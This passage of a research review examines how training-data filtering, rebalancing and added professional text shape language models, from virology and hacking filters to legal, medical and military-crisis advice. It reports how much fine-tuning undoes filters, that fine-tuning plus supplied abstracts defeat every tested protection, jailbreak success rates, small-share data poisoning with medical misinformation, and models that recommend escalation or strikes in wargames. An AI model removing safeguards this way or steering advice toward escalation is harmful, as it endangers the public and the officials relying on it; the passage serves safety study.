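The results also show that an average can hide gaps in a filter's coverage. In the largest model, more than three quarters of the drop in predicting viral sequences came from one family, the retroviruses. On a separate task, predicting the effects of mutations, filtering barely changed performance for the family that includes influenza. A developer could therefore report a large average effect even though the model could still predict some of the most worrying viruses.

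In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make the filtering of medical text harder to undo. After every 50 ordinary training steps, their method takes one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which makes the model less likely to predict them. The table shows how much fine-tuning on PubMed articles it took before models with about 1 billion weights could predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model.

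| Protection | PubMed tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning (further training to suppress the subject) | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

Suppression raised the amount of text needed to undo the filter from 0.10 million tokens, about the length of a novel, to 2.09 million, and the model predicted other text almost as well as before. But 2.09 million tokens is still very little for an attacker to collect.

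These figures are far below the 300 million tokens in the biology study, probably in large part because the teams measured recovery differently. A model can get better at predicting medical articles partly by learning their style, while the biology team tested particular facts. Glarou and Jaggi also chose the fine-tuning settings that undid each protection fastest. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks might work better than theirs. Comparing methods within one study is therefore safer than comparing token counts across studies. Rathi and Radford also found token removal harder to undo than document filtering.

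Someone could also undo a filter without meaning to attack the model. If a developer removed the race-adjusted kidney formula, a hospital might put it back by fine-tuning the model on old patient notes. Developers can use fine-tuning to restore knowledge deliberately. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a version fine-tuned on the removed material, which would not require training a second model from scratch.

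### Moonshot's hacking filter

Commercial developers often filter for general problems instead of particular kinds of dangerous knowledge. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and leaves filters for specific harms to future work.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed material about cyberattacks but kept general programming. On Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. It still scored higher than its predecessor.

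The comparison is useful because Moonshot had a similar unfiltered version, which outsiders studying a commercial model almost never have. But it doesn't isolate the effect of removing text, because the company also removed hacking tasks from reinforcement learning, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Removing those tasks may have had a larger effect than removing the documents.

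The drop is small compared with those in medicine and biology, where filtered models scored close to chance. One likely reason is that hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming. A model that can read code, spot mistakes and run tests can probably work out many attacks without having read about them. Casper and colleagues describe the overlap between attacking and defending computer systems as an unsolved problem for filtering. Moonshot's stated goal was also only to avoid releasing a model that would advance the most capable hacking systems, not to produce one that couldn't hack.

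### The limits of filtering

#### Information from outside

Filtering training data can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about threat-related biology, each based on the abstract of a research paper. When they included the abstract, models trained on filtered data answered well. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of a subject, prevented this. But no protection they tested, alone or in combination, worked when they both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

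*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that search tools create the same weakness. This can be an advantage for professional advice. If a developer had removed *Chevron* from the corpus, a lawyer could still paste in the opinion and ask about it. But a search could also return a 2015 opinion that applies *Chevron*, and the model might then present the old rule as current law.

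#### Label errors

Rathi and Radford randomly switched some of their classifier's labels and found that even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Lowering the threshold made up for a poor classifier in their larger models, but it also reduced performance on the subjects they wanted to keep. Classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents worked almost as well as those trained on labels for individual tokens.

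Real filtering mistakes are less random than switched labels, so they could leave particular kinds of text in the training data. Bengio and colleagues note that web text comes in many languages, that cultural bias affects decisions about what is harmful, and that harm often depends on context. A filter built from English papers on nuclear strategy might miss the same arguments in Russian, so a model could still learn them. A text can also change a model's behaviour without containing anything a filter would flag.

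*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists errors, cost and slow feedback among the main obstacles to this research.

#### Lost professional knowledge

A filter for biological weapons can easily remove text that doctors need. The word list used by O'Brien and colleagues included "pathogen", which appears in articles on hospital infections, food safety and vaccines. The filtered models did no worse on school and college biology, but the researchers left virology out of the tests of retained knowledge because it overlapped too much with the questions about biological threats. Their results therefore don't show how much the filter would harm a model that advises infectious disease specialists.

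Filtering could also remove legal knowledge. A filter for instructions on committing fraud would flag many court opinions, because judges explain in detail how a fraud worked. Removing those opinions would also remove the rules that the judges applied.

### Knowledge and tendencies

Bengio and colleagues conclude that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likewise suggests that filtering can keep models from learning complex scientific knowledge, but not from picking up simpler tendencies such as toxicity (insulting or hateful language).

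O'Brien and colleagues propose an explanation. Scientific facts are precise and appear in only a small share of documents, so a model that hasn't read those documents can't easily produce the facts. A tendency such as rudeness doesn't require precise knowledge, since a model can be rude using ordinary words that appear throughout its corpus.

One study tested models that another team had trained on text filtered to remove toxic and other harmful content. The filtered models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and prompts with several examples of bad behaviour could still make them misbehave. There is some evidence that training on such text can help a model learn to avoid bad behaviour.

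The explanation is plausible but speculative. The studies of biology and toxicity used different models, filters and tests, so their results may have differed for reasons other than the subject. Tice and colleagues found that removing text about AI did somewhat reduce misaligned choices, which suggests that filtering can have some effect on tendencies. A better test would remove equal amounts of text linked to a set of facts and to a tendency, using the same corpus and model size.

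If the explanation is right, filtering should work better on an outdated medical formula than on a readiness to escalate a conflict. The formula is a specific piece of knowledge, while the ideas that could teach a model to escalate are scattered across many kinds of writing.

### Outdated and escalatory text

The race-adjusted kidney formula is probably the easiest case. The 2009 version contains the number 1.159, so searching for that number near the word "Black" would find many of the passages that print the formula. But articles criticising the adjustment also contain the number, and deleting them would remove the explanation of why specialists abandoned it. A useful filter would have to distinguish passages that recommend the formula from passages that criticise it.

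Loss masking might be a good compromise. The model would read the old formula and learn to predict the criticism that follows, but training would never reward it for writing the formula. Rathi and Radford worried that a model might still learn something about masked tokens from reading them. Here that would be an advantage, because a doctor may need help interpreting an old test result.

The filters described above weren't designed to find outdated text, so researchers would need to test this separately. The experiment could be fairly cheap. A team could train small models on medical articles with the formula left in, masked or removed, and compare the probabilities they assign to the old and new formulas. It should also check whether the models can explain why the formula changed, in case masking removed that knowledge too.

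#### Overruled law

Outdated law is harder to find, because an opinion's wording doesn't show whether its rule is still in force. A filter based on age would delete *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), which is still good law, before *Chevron* (1984), which was overruled in 2024. A better filter would need a citator, a database that tracks how later decisions have treated each case.

It would also need to work on passages instead of whole documents. An opinion from 2010 might rely on *Chevron* in one paragraph and on a rule that is still valid in the next. Deleting the whole opinion would remove good law along with bad, but deleting only the paragraph on *Chevron* could make the judge's conclusion impossible to follow.

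Removing the old rule doesn't teach a model the new one either. Opinions since June 2024 would make up a larger share of the remaining text, but their number wouldn't change. If there were too few for the model to learn the new rule, it might invent one, much as the filtered medical models invented facts about bone cysts. A developer should therefore test whether the model gives the current rule, not just whether it has stopped giving the old one.

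#### Escalation

Removing all text about military crises from the training data would leave a model without the knowledge needed to give useful advice on a border dispute, and would not necessarily make it cautious.

A more selective filter would have to identify both what happens in a text and what the author thinks of it. A history of the Cuban missile crisis might quote advisers who wanted air strikes and then explain why President Kennedy chose a blockade. A memoir might describe a bombing campaign in detail to condemn it. A document filter would have to consider the ending, which could come hundreds of pages after the passages about attacks. A token filter that removed the calls for air strikes would also remove the option Kennedy rejected, so the model could learn less about restraint from the example.

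Even an accurate filter might change behaviour less than its developer hoped. Take the invented corpus of 1,000 crisis texts, 700 of which end in escalation, where an instruction to win is four times as common in the escalatory texts. Suppose a filter removes 80% of the escalatory texts and mistakenly removes 20% of the others. That leaves 140 escalatory texts and 240 others:

without the instruction: 140 / (140 + 240) ≈ 37%

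with the instruction: (140 × 4) / (140 × 4 + 240) = 70%

The filter lowers escalation from 70% to 37% without an instruction to win, but only from 90% to 70% with one. These figures assume that the filter is equally likely to miss a text whether or not it contains the instruction. The filter has a precision of about 90%, but it still deletes 62% of the corpus's material about crises. A real model may not follow these proportions, but the example shows why a developer should test a filtered model both with and without the instruction.

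People may also disagree about which texts are escalatory. A blockade is more aggressive than a diplomatic protest, but in the Cuban missile crisis it was the milder alternative to air strikes. A developer could check for such disagreement by asking several historians and military analysts to label the same few hundred documents. If they often disagreed, the developer would need to refine its definition of "escalatory" before training a classifier on their labels.

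## Adding and rebalancing text

A developer worried about escalatory writing could keep it and add accounts of crises that leaders defused, or show the model existing ones more often. It could also keep *Chevron* in the corpus and repeat the 2024 opinion that overruled it. The model would then still learn what an air strike is and what the old rule was, while filtering might remove that knowledge. The hard part is choosing how much of each kind of text to use, and developers designed their current methods of choosing for a different purpose.

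### How developers choose a mixture

Trying many mixtures on a full-size model would cost far too much, so developers experiment on small ones. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe the approach behind Olmo 3:

1. Train many tiny models, each on a different mixture. For a corpus divided into 24 subjects, they recommend at least 75 models, each with 30 million weights and 3 billion tokens of training.
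2. Test every model, and fit a curve that predicts its loss from the shares in its mixture.
3. Find the shares with the lowest predicted loss, with a limit on how often any text repeats, and train the large model on them.

The 75 small runs together need less than a tenth of the computing for one model with a billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens. Of the curves that Chen and colleagues compared, this one worked best:

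fᵢ(p) = cᵢ + exp(Aᵢ₁p₁ + Aᵢ₂p₂ + … + Aᵢₘpₘ)

Here fᵢ(p) is the predicted loss on task *i*, and p₁ to pₘ are the shares of the *m* sources. No mixture can bring the predicted loss below the constant cᵢ. Each A is the effect of one source on the task. If it is negative, a larger share of that source lowers the loss.

Suppose that for a set of legal questions c is 0.5, the A for case law is −2 and every other A is zero. With 5% case law, the predicted loss is 0.5 + e^(−0.1) ≈ 1.40. It falls to 1.17 with 20% and to 1.00 with 35%, so the second increase of 15 percentage points lowers the loss less than the first.

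The small models are a decent guide to larger ones. When the team trained models with either 30 million or a billion weights on the same mixtures, the mixtures ranked in a similar order at both sizes (a correlation of 0.89). In a test with 64 subjects and sources, a model trained on a mixture chosen this way matched the performance of one trained on the unadjusted corpus in about a third of the training steps.

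#### What the method optimises

The team averaged the loss over 52 tasks covering mathematics, coding and common-sense questions. Each task has a reference answer, and the loss is higher when the model assigns that answer a lower probability. The average therefore doesn't measure whether a mixture makes a model more cautious or balanced when several answers are defensible.

Ettinger and colleagues found that shifting the emphasis among mathematics, coding and general-question tasks produced different mixtures. Their chosen mixture greatly increased the share of science and software among Olmo 3's web pages, so the combined share of the other subjects must have fallen. If strategists published twice as much about restraint, a program that adjusts the mixture to improve coding scores could easily cancel out the increase.

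In principle, a developer could use the same method to choose a data mixture suited to giving advice. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, fitted a related formula that predicts a model's loss on any chosen text, and 10 to 20 mixtures were enough to fit it. They used it to find the mixture that would best train a model to predict a small set of high-quality text that developers use in post-training. A defence ministry could supply good briefing papers as the target text instead.

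But a model can be good at predicting cautious briefing papers and still recommend a strike. A better target would be the difference in loss between the two endings proposed earlier for an audit, one a strike and the other talks. Tiny models may be too weak for this. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) notes that researchers have validated automated methods only for simple general abilities, and that very small models become unreliable guides even for mathematics and code.

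Sources also interact. *RegMix* (2024), an earlier version of the method, found that for most sources the loss was hard to predict from that source's share alone. A developer that doubles the share of diplomatic history should therefore check which other sources it reduced to make room.

### Bad text that helps

Removing all bad text may be a mistake. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) found that filtering out toxic text made models less likely to produce it but worse at recognising it. They also found that fine-tuning reduced the effects of a corpus's age, sources and filters without eliminating them.

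In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when developers try to make models trained on toxic text less toxic. They trained models with a billion weights on a cleaned web corpus and added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, in amounts from 0% to 25%. The models then continued 3,000 passages from a test called Toxigen, many of them hostile to minority groups, and an automated tool scored the toxicity of the results from 0 to 100.

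| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example conversations | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering shifts the model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes. Without any treatment, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic. It was less toxic after every treatment, although training on example conversations made almost no difference. With steering, 10% 4chan text worked best, and larger amounts gave worse results.

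Li and colleagues propose that the 4chan posts gave the model a clearer concept of toxicity. A model has more concepts than internal dimensions, so concepts have to overlap. They measure the overlap, or entanglement, of concept *i* as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over all other concepts *j*

where each v is the direction that represents a concept inside the model. A value of 0 means that the concept is separate from all the others, and 1 means that it lies along the same line as another one. In a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, rare features were more entangled, and their entanglement fell as they became more common in training. If toxicity is rare in the corpus, suppressing it may therefore disturb unrelated concepts.

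The evidence from the language models fits this reasonably well. Simple classifiers detected toxicity about one percentage point better on average when they used the internal activity of a model trained with 25% 4chan data than when they used the clean model's. The average gain is small, but the 4chan model had more components whose activity was especially useful for detecting toxicity, and steering uses only the best 30.

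Comparing the two models at equal steering strength favours the one trained on 4chan, because strong steering damaged its prediction of ordinary text more than the other model's. At a similar level of damage, it still had a lower toxicity score, 8.2 against 19.8. Under strong steering, 38.5% of attempts to trick it into harmful answers succeeded, against 46% for the other model, though with 200 attempts that difference could be due to chance.

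The team kept the amount of clean text constant, so the models trained on 4chan posts also trained on more text overall. The experiment lacks a control model trained with the same number of polite forum posts instead, which would show whether the abuse itself made the difference.

#### Why filtering can still work

These results are consistent with the success of filtering in biology and medicine. As O'Brien and colleagues suggested, a filter can remove precise facts but not rudeness. Even the model trained only on clean text scored 41.4. A model also has to recognise insults to avoid them, whereas it can avoid explaining how to make a virus more infectious without having learned how.

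Adding 4chan posts to the training data is risky for open-weight models because the benefit depends on steering. Anyone who downloaded the model and switched off the steering would have a more toxic model than one trained without the posts. Filtered knowledge, by contrast, stays missing when someone else runs the model, at least until they fine-tune it.

Escalatory text is probably more like toxic text than virology text as training data. A model trained without any escalatory advice might not recognize that a "temporary exclusion zone" is a blockade. That would be a reason to keep such advice in the corpus and use post-training to teach the model when not to follow it. Nobody seems to have tested this, and Li and colleagues leave traits other than toxicity to future work.

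### Adding professional text

Developers can also continue pretraining a general model on text from one profession. This takes much less compute than training a model from scratch, and it greatly increases that text's share of the data late in training.

#### Defence

*SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) adapted an open model with 8 billion weights to defence. The researchers collected 8,119 doctrinal and government publications from the US armed forces and the Department of War, which came to 107 million tokens after cleaning. That is about 0.002% of the size of Olmo 3's pretraining mix, so even a fairly complete set of public American doctrine would be a tiny fraction of a general corpus.

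After continued pretraining on the doctrine, the team trained the model on 255,000 questions and answers about doctrine and defence news, mixed with general conversations. They then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. They used 973 multiple-choice questions to test versions of the model trained without some of these stages.

| Training added to the base model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
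| None | 72.0% |
| Doctrine only | 78.5% |
| Questions and answers only | 80.3% |
| Questions and answers, then preference pairs | 84.6% |
| All three stages | 86.0% |

Training on doctrine helped by itself but added only 1.4 percentage points, or 14 questions, once the other stages were in place. A model had written many of the practice questions from the same doctrine, so the adapted model could have learned much of the content from them.

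The adapted model beat a 30-billion-weight general model from the same family, which scored 78.1%. GPT-5 scored 92.2% without adaptation, but it may have had an advantage because the team used it to discard questions whose answers it judged unsound.

Park and colleagues tested knowledge of doctrine, understanding of defence news and general ability, but not whether the model became more likely to recommend force. The versions in the last two rows differ only in whether the model had continued pretraining on doctrine, so running both on the CSIS crises would show whether doctrine itself shifts the advice. The team plans to offer the models under research-only terms.

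#### Medicine

Further training on medical text reliably raises small models' exam scores but doesn't necessarily make them better than a larger general model. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) adapted three models using 7.3 million medical pages selected from a German web corpus. They then merged each adapted model with its original version to restore its ability to follow instructions.

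Adaptation raised the average score of one model with 7 billion weights from 59.1% to 65.3% across four German medical tests. A general model with 24 billion weights scored 71.9% without adaptation, and adapting it added only 3 points. The adapted models also tended to mix languages and give longer answers.

*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), by Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, tracked eight smaller models through continual pre-training. A judge model scored their answers to open questions against those of the original models. These preference scores reached 90% of their total gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while exam accuracy took 3.5 billion. Clarity and helpfulness peaked early, but factual accuracy kept improving. With so few models, the difference in speed could be chance (p = 0.06), but the pattern is worrying because a briefly trained model might sound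 competent before it has learned enough medicine.

The team also ran a test closer to real advice, scoring the models on 180 health conversations against criteria that physicians wrote. Only two of the eight models scored higher than their original versions. Most of the conversations were machine translations, so the results may understate the benefit. Still, a hospital should not assume that a model with better exam results gives better advice.

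#### Law

The evidence for law is thinner. According to Doll and colleagues, Malaquias Junior and colleagues (2025) continued the pretraining of models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights on Portuguese legal, medical and accounting text. The specialised models beat general ones of the same size, by a margin that grew with size. But the study measured only how well the models predicted exam material, so it doesn't show whether they would advise a client to settle or sue. SaulLM-54B's poor recall in the citation tests is another reason not to expect too much from legal text alone.

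#### Advice and exam scores

None of these studies of adapted models measured whether professional text changed what a model recommends when several answers are defensible. The best evidence still comes from Maslenkova and colleagues, who found that a medical corpus changed which patients very small models favoured for painkillers.

*DeEscalWild* (2026) comes closer to measuring escalation. It reports that fine-tuning five open-weight models raised the rate at which simulated police encounters calmed down. However, the fine-tuned models played the civilian, while the officer had instructions to use standard de-escalation techniques. The rate may have risen because fine-tuning made the civilians easier to calm, in which case the result would be weak evidence about the advice a model would give the officer.

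### Writing more about restraint

Panda and Reddie blame escalation partly on a lack of writing about restraint, so they want strategists to publish more about how to get out of crises and end wars. They suggest that writers may have a responsibility to consider what models will learn from their work. The proposal would have some value even if it didn't affect models, because human leaders might need the same advice.

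#### How much text

Suppose strategists wrote 1,000 new essays of 5,000 tokens each, or 5 million tokens in all. Ettinger and colleagues repeated the best web pages in Olmo 3's pretraining data up to seven times. Even repeated seven times, the essays would make up only 0.0006% of that data.

The amount of text needed depends on which earlier experiment is the better guide. The documents about well-behaved AIs that changed models' choices made up about 1% of training. Reaching 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining would take about 1.7 million essays, even if each were repeated seven times. In the experiment on medical misinformation, 0.001% of the data was enough to make models more harmful. Reaching that share of Olmo 3's pretraining would take about 1,700 essays with the same repetition.

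The larger figure is probably too high, because the relevant share may be of writing about crises, not of the whole corpus. The smaller figure may be too low, because false claims about particular medical topics are much narrower than a general preference for restraint.

A developer could give the essays more influence by saving them for midtraining, as Ettinger and colleagues recommend for small but valuable sources. Filling 1% of Olmo 3's 100 billion midtraining tokens would take about 29,000 essays. Strategists can't arrange this themselves, and paywalled essays might not reach the corpus.

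#### Which kind of text

The kind of essay added may matter more than the number. In the invented corpus of 1,000 crisis texts, 700 escalate. An instruction to win appears in 280 of these and in 30 of the others. Adding 400 ordinary accounts of restraint, a tenth of them with the instruction, makes the number of texts that escalate equal to the number that don't. But 280 of the 350 texts with the instruction, or 80%, still escalate.

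Adding 2,500 ordinary accounts would bring that figure down to 50%. So would adding only 250 accounts of leaders who had orders to win and still held back. Real models won't follow this arithmetic exactly, but it suggests that general essays praising diplomacy would be an inefficient remedy. Panda and Reddie's suggestion that strategists write about tolerating defeat seems much better targeted.

Models could write such accounts in bulk, as they did in the experiments on AI conduct. But thousands of invented crises could teach a model false history, or teach it that opponents always respond well to concessions. Historians would need to check a sample, and the documents should make clear that the events are fictional.

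No one seems to have tested the proposal directly. The retraining experiment described earlier, in which accounts of defused crises replace strategic literature, would come close to doing so. It should include cases where restraint is a mistake, since a model that always recommends negotiation would give bad advice to a country under attack.

#### Who decides the balance

One option is to match history, so that the same share of crises end in war in the corpus as in the historical record. Historians would first have to agree on what counts as a crisis, and even an accurate record may be a poor guide to nuclear war, because two nuclear powers have never fought one. Another option is to aim for the advice a panel of experts considers best, but American, Chinese and Pakistani experts would probably disagree about when a threat is justified.

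In practice the developer decides the balance of the training text, usually without saying so. A developer who chooses a mixture to improve coding scores also sets the balance between war reporting and diplomatic history, even if unintentionally. A company that deliberately added text about restraint would influence the advice its model gave to every government that used it. That may well be better than leaving the balance to chance, but the company should at least publish what it added and test the model's advice before and after adding it.

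### Supplying documents at the time of use

A user can instead put chosen documents in the prompt, or connect the model to a database that finds relevant ones. This often works better for facts. A law firm can add a ruling on the day it comes out, and a hospital can supply the current kidney formula without waiting for a new model. Doll and colleagues also recommend this kind of retrieval where factual precision matters most, because further training on medical text raised accuracy only modestly.

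It is less clear that supplying documents changes a model's disposition. In the wargame by Elbaum and Panter, the 50-word summary of escalation research did far less to reduce escalation than the instruction to consider de-escalation. It also did less than two other changes that supplied no research. Asking the model to plan how to avoid unwanted reactions cut the average escalation score by 28%, and making its output less random cut it by up to 48%.

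However, this isn't a very good test of supplying documents, because the summary was tiny compared with the 1,800-word prompt and mostly described how adversaries might react, without recommending restraint. A full case study of a crisis that leaders defused might have more effect. Elbaum and Panter suggest retrieval as a next step but did not try it.

In simulations published by RUSI, Leo Keay gave a model far more text: doctrine, historical cases and findings from wargames. Keay also required it to weigh escalation against restraint before each decision. Nuclear use, when it occurred, was usually limited. But Keay does not report any runs without the documents, so the scenarios or the requirement to weigh both sides could account for this result.

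When officials supply the documents, they can see the balance and change it. A ministry could include its own doctrine, an opponent's doctrine and a history of failed ultimatums, and another ministry could choose differently. But an official who already favours a strike can supply only documents that support one. Text in the training corpus reaches every user, including those who would not think to ask for opposing views.

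A team could compare the two remedies using one open model and a few hundred essays on restraint. It would train one version on the essays during midtraining and have another retrieve the relevant ones when given a crisis scenario. For each version, it would also need a control that used unrelated political essays in the same way. If retrieval worked as well as training, strategists would do better to write short case studies that officials can attach to a question than to hope that a developer's web crawler finds their articles.
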